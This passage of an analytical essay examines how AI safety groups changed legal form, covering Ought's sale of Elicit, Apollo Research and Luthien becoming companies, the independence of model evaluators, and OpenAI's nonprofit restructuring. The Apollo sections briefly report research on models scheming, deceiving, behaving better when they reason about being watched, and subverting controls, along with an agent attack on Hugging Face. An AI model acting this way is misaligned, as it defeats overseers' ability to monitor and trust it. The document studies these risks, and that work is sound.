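| 2025 | $8.19 million | $0.04 million | $10.10 million |

In the year to February 2025, Ought spent $43,510, less than 2 percent of what it had spent the year before. That might pay for accountants, insurance and a little legal advice, but not a research team. In January 2026, the spin-off announcement was still at the top of Ought's list of updates. Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc* page still listed it as a charity in October 2026, with an old mission statement saying it is building Elicit.

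Ought's net assets fell by about $3.75 million in the year of the sale, but its expenses exceeded its revenue by only $250,000. Something else accounts for the other $3.5 million. Ought may, for example, have transferred cash to Elicit, returned a gift or corrected its earlier accounts. Its revenue that year included $795,000 for services, compared with $4,000 the year before. Customers may have paid some of this to use Elicit before the new company took it over, or the money may be connected with the sale.

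Then, in a year when it did almost nothing, Ought had revenue of $8.2 million. Elicit's Series A came in the last month of that financial year, so the two may be related. But US charities normally report a rise in the paper value of their shares separately from revenue, so it seems more likely that Ought sold some shares, received a large gift or recorded shares it hadn't previously counted. If the whole sum was Elicit shares at the Series A valuation, they would be about 8 percent of the company, but this is only a guess.

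Whether Ought's inactivity is a choice depends on what the $10.1 million consists of. If it is mostly cash, the charity could run a research group of its old size for about three years. If it is mostly shares in Elicit, which is private, Ought may have no way to spend it until someone buys the company or it goes public. The directors also may not want to start again without the people who left.

### Would Elicit have grown anyway?

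Elicit's monthly users grew about fortyfold from August 2022 to early 2025. Most of that relative growth came before Elicit became a company, so it isn't a strong argument for becoming one. Monthly users rose twentyfold, from about 10,000 to more than 200,000, in the 13 months before the announcement, and Elicit was a charity's project for nearly all of that time. They doubled over the next 17 months. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably helped by making many more people curious about AI tools.

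The second period looks better in absolute terms, since Elicit added about 200,000 monthly users in each. A large product also needs more computing power and support, and Ought might have had to limit access or cut features if donations hadn't kept up. Investment may therefore have done more to keep Elicit popular than to make it popular. Nobody can tell how Elicit would have fared at a charity without a similar product that stayed at one for comparison.

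Popularity is also only loosely related to safety. In 2022 users told Ought that Elicit saved them one or two hours a week. If a tenth of its 400,000 monthly users saved one hour a week, the total would equal the working hours of about 1,000 full-time researchers. Time saved at Genentech may lead to better medicine, but it does little for alignment. People who build more powerful AI also read papers, and one questioner asked in 2022 whether Elicit might speed up their work too.

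More specifically, Ought hoped that Elicit would help people reason better. Elicit could easily have the opposite effect on someone looking for papers that support what they already believe. To counter this, Ought added a feature that looks for papers with different conclusions, and it chose not to rank papers higher for being widely cited. It also said it would probably run a formal evaluation at some point, perhaps a randomized trial. Such a trial could give some researchers Elicit and others an ordinary search engine, then have experts judge their conclusions without knowing which tool each person used. General AI assistants can now search the literature too, so a useful trial would have to include one.

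The loss to safety research is just as hard to measure. Ought was a small group, and it named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in continuing this kind of work. It had also released a software library and a tutorial for building systems out of checkable steps. The size of the loss depends on whether other researchers used these to run the experiments Ought would have run. If they mostly worked on something else, the field lost several years of research by one of the few teams devoted to the problem.

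Selling Elicit didn't legally require Ought to stop. Ought had roughly $2 million left in February 2024. If that was cash, it could have employed four researchers for about two years, at $250,000 a year each including overheads. They could have tested process supervision on Elicit's real questions and published the results, if the sale agreement had given them access. But the researchers best suited to this were probably the ones who had built Elicit, and Ought had always argued that the research and the product belonged together. A charity that wants to continue its research after a sale would do better to settle who will stay, and what data they can use, before it agrees to the price.

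## Apollo Research and Luthien: safety groups that became companies in 2026

Ought sold one product and remained a nearly inactive charity, whereas Apollo Research moved almost everything into a company in January 2026, including its policy work and the tests that AI companies use to find out whether their models deceive people. Luthien, a much smaller group, became a company soon afterwards. Apollo's case is more awkward than Luthien's because Apollo is paid partly for its opinion of the companies that pay it.

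### Why Apollo left its fiscal sponsor

Apollo began in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities. At launch, it said it might later become a company, and it says it was open with foundations about this from then on. Donors who disliked the idea therefore had a chance to refuse or ask for conditions, but the early notice doesn't show whether the company later paid a fair price for the nonprofit's work.

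In its December 2024 update, Apollo's main complaint was about money. It was still looking for philanthropic funders who would commit at least $1 million each on a recurring basis, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). Apollo had added five full-time staff in six months, and its first-choice candidates had accepted every offer, so being unable to give staff shares wasn't holding back recruitment at that point. Competition for researchers may have become tougher by 2026.

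Apollo announced its move to a PBC on January 20, 2026, and gave three reasons. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and Apollo thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. Safety research and tools were also far behind what the risks required, and catching up would take a much larger organization. Finally, Apollo expected AI to spread through the whole economy and make safety a large market, which it wanted to help create.

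Demand alone is a weak reason to become a company, because a nonprofit can sign contracts too. By December 2024 Apollo was already working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. But it couldn't sell shares to fund a product before customers paid for it. That limit fits the other two reasons better, along with Apollo's statement that it raised investment to build its product. The case for the conversion depends mostly on whether a group like Apollo should have a product. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, thinks it should, and Apollo says it chooses problems whose solutions should carry over to much more capable AI.

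### What the company bought and who paid for it

The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at the outside valuation, but Apollo didn't announce the price or the size of its seed round. Fifty Years led the round, as it had led Elicit's. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and several individuals. None of those named develops frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time.

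The round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take. This doesn't show that the nonprofit sold its research too cheaply, because the team was part of what investors wanted.

Donors still pay for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research. This may be sensible, since few investors want to fund advice to governments. But if Apollo would have spent $1 million of its own money on governance, a $1 million governance grant lets it spend that money on its product instead. A donor who wants more governance work therefore has to find out what Apollo would have done without the grant.

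The nonprofit's future was still undecided when Apollo announced the move. Apollo said the nonprofit's remaining funds could support the field of evaluations, the science of scheming, and policy on loss of control. The company works in all three areas, so whoever runs the nonprofit may have to decide whether to give the company a grant.

### The mission seats

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors, so that some directors could put the mission first instead of balancing it against profit. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders. The board had only three seats in January 2026, so it had one mission director.

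The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. His refusal is strong evidence that he will speak up even when it could cost him money.

However, the other two directors can outvote him. The mission director will have a quarter of the votes on a board of four and a fifth on a board of five. A board of six will have two mission directors, who will again have a third of the votes. Apollo's announcement doesn't mention a veto over any decision, such as a sale of the company. Without one, a mission director can read the board's papers, record objections and resign publicly. This may embarrass a company that depends on trust, but it can't block the board's decisions.

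Apollo also didn't announce who appoints mission directors or who can remove them. If shareholders can replace a director whose decisions they dislike, the special mandate protects very little. Apollo said it was still working on other governance measures.

### What changed during 2026

The clearest result of the conversion is Watcher, a product that businesses use to oversee AI coding agents, which can leak secrets or do things nobody asked them to do. One part of Watcher monitors an agent as it works and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Another part lets staff review their agents' past actions and investigate failures.

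Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, its home page in December 2026, puts Watcher's use at trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a month. A few businesses with many busy agents could produce that much text, so the figure is a poor guide to Watcher's sales or the harm it has prevented.

Watcher is a direct result of Apollo becoming a company, since Apollo raised its seed round to build products. On the monitoring team, researchers design ways of catching bad behaviour, product staff turn them into something customers can use, and failures in use give the researchers new problems. Apollo also intends to publish its findings so that AI companies can improve their own monitoring. Donors might have funded the research, but few would have paid for a security product aimed at multinational companies.

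Apollo's research priorities changed too, though becoming a company explains much less of this change. Apollo was best known for evaluations, in which it put existing models in situations where they might deceive people and recorded what the models did. By May 2026 evaluations had become its second priority, after what it calls the science of scheming. Apollo argues that researchers can't predict what the next generation of models will do by testing today's. It now studies whether future models will have harmful preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail.

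For instance, AI companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models on long tasks. Apollo is studying whether this makes models more prone to deceive, break rules or acquire resources. It has also found models reasoning about whether anybody is overseeing them, and they appear to behave better when they reason this way. More training might therefore teach a model to satisfy its overseers without making it safer.

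This change is hard to explain as a search for revenue, because AI companies have an immediate use for evaluations of models they are about to release, while a theory of how scheming develops has no obvious buyer. In January Apollo had promised to invest more in evaluations as well as research and governance, so anyone who mainly valued the evaluations might be disappointed. Apollo has continued to do them, though, and its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

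Apollo's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has become less visible. In its first year, Apollo had an interpretability team that published three papers, according to Apollo Research (2024), but interpretability isn't one of the three areas on its current home page. Two of Apollo's co-founders have moved to Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, so the change may be due more to departures than to investors.

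Apollo has also opened an office in San Francisco. Three people worked there in May 2026, and Apollo hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year. It was hiring there for both monitoring and scheming research, so investors' money probably helped but may not have been the only reason for opening it. Apollo planned to open another in Washington, DC, in June, citing growing interest from the US government.

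Apollo's conversion probably had little to do with the most prominent event of its year, an agreement to place six of its staff inside OpenAI. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and worked with OpenAI in 2025 on training models not to scheme, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. OpenAI also chose the nonprofits METR and Transluce for the programme.

### Clients, partners and possible competitors

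OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo is one of several that do, but its other dealings with OpenAI complicate its position. It normally expects payment for evaluations, and it does joint research with OpenAI. It also sells Watcher, a tool for overseeing coding agents, while OpenAI makes a coding agent, Codex, with an automatic review feature that Apollo has tested for weaknesses. If AI companies build good enough checks into their own agents, fewer businesses will need Watcher.

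So Apollo has reasons to be both too kind to OpenAI and too harsh. It may soften its criticism to win another contract. But it also sells protection against misbehaving agents, so it gains if people think agents misbehave often and their makers fail to notice. One of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI is to assess whether the company could detect a model reasoning about subverting its controls. A finding that it couldn't would be valuable to the public, but would also benefit Watcher. Readers can't tell which incentive was stronger in a particular report, so they can't assume that the two cancel out.

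Eight weeks before announcing the conversion, Apollo published some of its rules on these conflicts in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It doesn't accept payment that depends on what it finds. It refuses grants and investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, though it generally asks them to pay a fair market price for the work. People with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research. It justifies charging by arguing that evaluation should grow into a proper industry, but says other ways of paying for evaluations may become promising later.

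The ban on grants and investments is a real restriction. Anthropic, for example, has invested in Goodfire, which also has an agreement with OpenAI. The rule on payment is less reassuring, because it covers one contract at a time. A client that pays the agreed fee after a damning report can still decline to hire Apollo again. If four AI companies each provided a quarter of Apollo's income from evaluations, offending one would put that quarter at risk, and very few other companies could replace it. Money from Watcher or from investors would make the loss easier to bear, an advantage of the conversion that Apollo's announcement doesn't mention.

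The published rules also have gaps. The rule on financial interests covers an employee who owns shares in OpenAI, but apparently not one whose shares in Apollo would gain value if Watcher sold well. The rules also don't cover investors in Apollo who own part of an AI company. Apollo published only some details of its policy, so its internal rules may cover both cases.

Some critics object to the evaluations themselves as well as to who pays for them. An adviser to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations do little good unless the law keeps dangerous models off the market, and knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked or delayed. The adviser also thinks evaluations wrongly leave outsiders to show that a particular model is dangerous. With experts warning of human extinction, the adviser argues, AI companies should have to show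 that their work is safe.

The critic also argues that evaluators aren't independent. AI companies decide who may test their models, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and people move between these companies and the evaluators. Insiders told the critic that they couldn't publicly oppose AI companies without losing access to the models.

The critic's complaint that evaluators test the companies' models for free, at the expense of donors and taxpayers, fits Apollo badly. Apollo asks the companies to pay, which replaces the subsidy with a commercial conflict of interest. The complaint about evaluators' closeness to the companies fits better. Apollo's home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, which is strange for a group that is supposed to judge OpenAI's models.

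Defenders of evaluations reply that laws on AI now exist, including an EU code of practice that calls for outside evaluation of some serious risks. They add that lawmakers can more easily require a test that someone already knows how to run. One defender compared the movement of staff between AI companies and evaluators to that between banks and financial regulators, where expertise is also scarce, and thought critics should judge evaluators by their decisions, not their colleagues or friends. That seems fair to the individuals. But a legal duty to get tested does not make the tester independent if the company still chooses the tester and decides what the tester can see.

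### A public dispute with OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might do its worst damage while only its developer is using it. The extent of the damage can also depend on the developer's monitoring, which a test of the model alone doesn't examine.

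The agreement Apollo announced on November 16 was narrower than what Altman had promised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six staff were to spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls, and whether they do so in tests or in internal use. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that affects its conclusions.

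If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This might well deter an employee with something embarrassing to report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its protocols, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

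Less than three weeks later, the two sides were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI now took the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access the company had intended to give. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks were continuing. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

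The dispute is some of the best evidence so far on whether business ties keep Apollo quiet, and it mostly counts in Apollo's favour. A senior employee contradicted the company's most prominent partner during a negotiation. But he was asking for more access, which would help Apollo's own work as well as the public. Apollo would face a harder test if it had to report that OpenAI's training makes its models untrustworthy, and then ask OpenAI for another contract.

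The dispute also supports the critics' point about access. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), but it accepted them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. An evaluator offered poor terms must accept them to learn anything, but doing so may make a weak inspection look respectable. Apollo's right to describe the limits publicly reduces that danger, provided people read the caveats.

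### How METR compares

METR refuses money from AI companies, so it can't lose a contract by publishing bad news. It also has no monitoring product that bad news would help sell. Its donors may still have preferences, and those who give because they fear AI may find alarming results more interesting.

But METR also depends on AI companies for access. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, shortly before OpenAI published Apollo's assessment of the same model. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, and the models' unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post.

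METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a broader exercise with similar limits. AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

Transluce describes its terms at OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

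| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | PBC | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Who pays | Clients, investors and donors | Mostly donors; no money from AI companies | No payment from OpenAI for its pilot |
| Who grants access to OpenAI's models | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's power over publication | Redactions in the pilot, but not merely for unfavourable findings | Approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol post | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

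METR and Transluce have stayed nonprofits, which changes who funds them, but they still have the other two kinds of dependence. Apollo's publication terms even look slightly better than METR's were in June, probably because the two agreements cover different work and because one predates the Hugging Face attack and the other came after it. Legal form probably has little to do with the difference. Evaluators, whether nonprofits or companies, would gain more from a legal right to inspect AI companies than from changing their own legal form.

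Even so, METR's position is simpler to defend. Someone who doubts an Apollo report has to consider Apollo's contracts, its product and its staff's shares. For a METR report, the main questions are what the AI company let METR see and what it removed from the report.

### Luthien's quicker conversion

Luthien also makes safety tools for coding agents, so it may compete with Apollo for customers. Its founders, Jai Dhyani and Scott Wofford, turned it into a company mainly to save time. Businesses were adopting coding agents quickly, and Luthien didn't want to wait for grants. The founders had also joined Seldon Lab, a startup accelerator, for a programme in San Francisco from January to April 2026 that required a for-profit company. Accelerators give young companies a few months of advice and contacts, usually in exchange for shares.

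While the IRS ruling on its tax-deductible status was pending, Luthien lacked one of the main advantages of being a nonprofit, which made the decision to convert easier. But the wait would have ended eventually, and converting is much harder to undo because investors rarely give back their shares. A four-month programme would be a weak reason to convert on its own. The founders' wish to sell a product quickly is a better reason, though a nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary might also have been able to do that.

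The conversion was simple. Luthien set up a Delaware PBC as its main operating organization, contacted everyone who had funded the nonprofit, and agreed separately with each funder on what to do with their grant. This is practical for a young group with a few supporters, but an organization with dozens of restricted grants would need far longer.

Luthien also didn't need a valuation, because the company already held the founders' intellectual property. This works only for property the founders originally owned, so founders who may want to convert later would be wise to settle who owns their code before they write much of it.

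Luthien compares its approach to Apollo's, but its main safeguard is different. The founders hold a special class of shares with seven times the usual voting rights. If every other share has one vote, founders who own 30 percent of the company have 75 percent of the votes, and they keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the shares. They could therefore sell most of the company to investors and still control it, provided they vote together and don't give investors control over particular decisions in a later funding round.

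This protects the mission from investors but not from the founders. Both founders have signed pledges committing them to the mission, but if they changed their minds or badly needed money, no independent director would be responsible for objecting. At Apollo, Kokotajlo has that job, but the company hasn't announced any similar voting power to protect him from shareholders. Luthien would be better protected if it added a director like him, which its charter already allows. A separate body, the Mission Guardian Entity, would elect this director, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, elects some of Anthropic's directors.

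Luthien has put off filling the seat, with no deadline, because it wants the structure to develop as the company grows. That is understandable, since its two founders may not want to consult a third person on every decision. But the seat will probably be easiest to fill while the founders still control the company and no large investor cares who sits in it.

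## OpenAI: a nonprofit parent and its commercial arm

Apollo and Luthien chose their safeguards while they were small and had few outside shareholders, but OpenAI has had to maintain its safeguards while raising tens of billions of dollars from investors. Its nonprofit has held formal control throughout. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used that control to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff and Microsoft, the largest investor, opposed the decision, and within five days the directors agreed to reinstate him.

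### Donations and the profit cap

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In its legally binding certificate of incorporation, they defined its purpose as funding AI research and producing technology that would benefit the public, and declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The better-known OpenAI Charter is a separate statement of principles from 2018. OpenAI usually sums up its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

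Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion, according to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026), but OpenAI has put its total donations at about $130 million. Musk gave $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Even the full pledge would have met only a small part of OpenAI's need for capital, since Microsoft alone has invested more than $13 billion, about 100 times what donors gave.

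In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary so that it could raise capital and offer staff a stake. Investors and employees received rights to part of the subsidiary's profits, with a limit on how much each could receive, rather than ordinary shares. The limit for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

Under this capped-profit structure, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits before the cap was $3 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it was $600 million, they would keep all of it.

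A cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits investors' returns from an ordinary success. If that multiple applied to the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019, Microsoft could have received $100 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that stake. The cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI built AGI and earned more than any company ever had.

### Control without most of the profit

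Since 2019, OpenAI's lawyers have kept control rights, such as the power to choose the board, separate from economic rights, which are claims on money.

| Structure | Who controls the work | Who has a claim on the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015–2019 | The nonprofit's board | Nobody |
| Capped-profit subsidiary, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the nonprofit |
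| Plan of December 2024, which OpenAI dropped | The company's board, without the nonprofit above it | All shareholders, including the nonprofit, with no cap |
| PBC since October 2025 | A company board that the nonprofit appoints | All shareholders, including the nonprofit, with no cap |

Murray and Andhov think the commercial subsidiary became the real decision-maker after 2019, even though the nonprofit kept formal control. They cite OpenAI's growing secrecy as an early sign. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only to paying users and kept the model's workings secret. Safety worries could also explain some of this caution, and the founders had promised to share technology openly only "when applicable". A later conflict between the directors and the company's leaders gave better evidence of who was in control.

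### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that they had lost confidence in him and that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

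By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Altman returned on November 22. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

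The employees could make this threat because Microsoft already supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and held rights to use OpenAI's technology. People who leave an ordinary employer together have to leave the code and equipment behind, but OpenAI's staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft. The nonprofit would then have controlled a company with almost no employees.

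The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, around three times its valuation earlier that year. An employee whose stake had been worth $500,000 could expect about $1.5 million, or very little if the company collapsed. Nearly everyone who signed the letter therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back. Many probably also admired him, or signed because their colleagues had, and nobody can separate these motives now.

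Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests won. That is a fair description of the result, but the directors also handled the dismissal badly, giving the staff almost no evidence for their decision. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not a worry about product safety, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. If the directors had been able to point to a specific danger, they might have kept more of the staff on their side, but they would still have faced an investor willing and able to hire everyone who disagreed with them.

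### The plan to end nonprofit control

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. They could reportedly demand the money back with 9 percent interest if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. Two years of simple interest would have come to about $1.2 billion.

OpenAI published its plan that December. The commercial arm would become a PBC with ordinary shares and would run the business, leaving the nonprofit with no power over the technology it was founded to guide. In exchange for its rights, the nonprofit would get shares in the company, which would have made it one of the richest charities in the world. It would pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

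The two state attorneys general with authority over the nonprofit were already involved. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had opened a review on October 9, 2024. In January 2025, Rob Bonta of California was asking how OpenAI planned to move assets out of its charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). A coalition of California charities petitioned Bonta to protect those assets. Former OpenAI employees, academics and others signed an open letter from a campaign called Not For Private Gain, named after the phrase in the 2015 certificate. They argued that control over AGI was the nonprofit's most important asset and that selling it at any price would defeat the purpose of having it.

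OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter dated May 15 that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts", and that it was meeting all its legal obligations. Ten days earlier, however, it had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, which was much of what the critics wanted. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also credited its talks with them and advice from civic leaders.

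OpenAI went ahead with the rest of the plan. In September 2025 the chair of its board, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that OpenAI had a non-binding agreement with Microsoft (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). The recapitalization, which exchanged the old profit rights for ordinary shares and ended the profit cap, closed on October 28. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, compared with 27 percent for Microsoft.

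The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Taylor (2025) also reported in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning practical defences against AI risks. The Foundation can claim additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

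Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and its claim on any consumer hardware OpenAI makes, according to Fortune (2025). In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. OpenAI can now buy computing power elsewhere, so Microsoft has less leverage over it than in 2023. But the two companies still depend heavily on each other, and if a future board dismissed a popular chief executive, other large AI companies might be just as eager to hire the staff.

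### What the attorneys general obtained

The Foundation chooses the company's board through special shares called Class N. While it holds them, it has the sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them, though that power isn't explicitly exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or sell material assets. It also generally needs approval to create new shares with a vote on directors, so investors can't buy enough stock to outvote the nonprofit.

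These powers appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) the day before the deal closed. Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and the memorandum ends only if both agree. Delaware set very similar conditions for not objecting. The main terms are below, each with what seems to be its most important weakness.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main weakness |
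|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's board | The Foundation appoints every director | The Foundation's own board may decide to give up its Class N shares |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits | The company's charter doesn't define these decisions |
| Risky models | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The committee consists of a few part-time directors |
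| Separate directors | Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director must have no seat on the company's board | All the others can sit on both boards |
| Help for the Foundation | The company provides staff, research and models without charge, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements | The same people may be on both sides of a disagreement |
| Major changes | The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state | California gets notice but no automatic veto |
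| Reporting | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission, and its senior staff meet California's lawyers every quarter | Meetings only help if the officials learn what to ask |

Directors of a PBC usually balance profit against public benefit, and the rule on safety decisions is the largest departure from that practice. Its reach depends on what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon obviously counts, but it is less clear whether buying twice as much computing power or launching a companion chatbot for lonely people does. If the directors treat such choices as business decisions, they may weigh profit as usual.

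Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI uses charitable assets for their intended purpose and puts safety first (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's directors tried to do so in 2023 and failed, which mostly supports his point.

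### The first year under the agreement

After the deal closed, the campaigners at Not For Private Gain argued that its effect would depend on how OpenAI carried it out, and listed five indicators to watch over the following year. A year later, another group of critics judged in the *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

Their strongest evidence is the overlap between the two boards. In October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, including two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards in July. The other two directors were Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had helped approve Ought's sale of Elicit. Christiano joined on September 9, during the uproar over the attack on Hugging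 Face and about six weeks before the deadline for the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board.

California's text refers to a "current" director who will serve only on the Foundation's board, which might mean an existing director should have left the company's board. Delaware asked only for two separate directors, and the critics accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

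Christiano knows far more about AI safety than most directors of any company, and he may persuade colleagues who trust his judgement. But he and Kolter have two of the 11 votes, so to win a vote against the company's wishes, they would need the support of four of the nine directors who also serve the company. Those nine could decide at one meeting that the company should release a model, and at the next whether the Foundation should stop it. California requires them to take yearly training on their two sets of duties. The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

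OpenAI responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that the conflict is smaller than it looks. The company and the Foundation have the same mission, and Taylor argues that the Foundation will have more to give away as the company grows. He called the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Directors who serve on both boards also know the company well, which part-time outsiders often don't. The argument works for most decisions but is weakest when a safety measure would be expensive, and OpenAI accepted a special rule for those decisions.

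The critics also object to directors' and executives' other investments. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares. Altman had more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes are clearly conflicts of interest, but whether OpenAI lost money through them depends on the prices it paid and who approved each deal.

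Some of the report card's evidence on safety is weaker. It claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed earlier, in 2024. It also claims that OpenAI must give the Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources. California's text is less direct and entitles the Foundation to whatever help it reasonably needs from the company. OpenAI did remove an explicit mention of safety from a statement of its mission, though it agreed not to change the mission in its certificate of incorporation.

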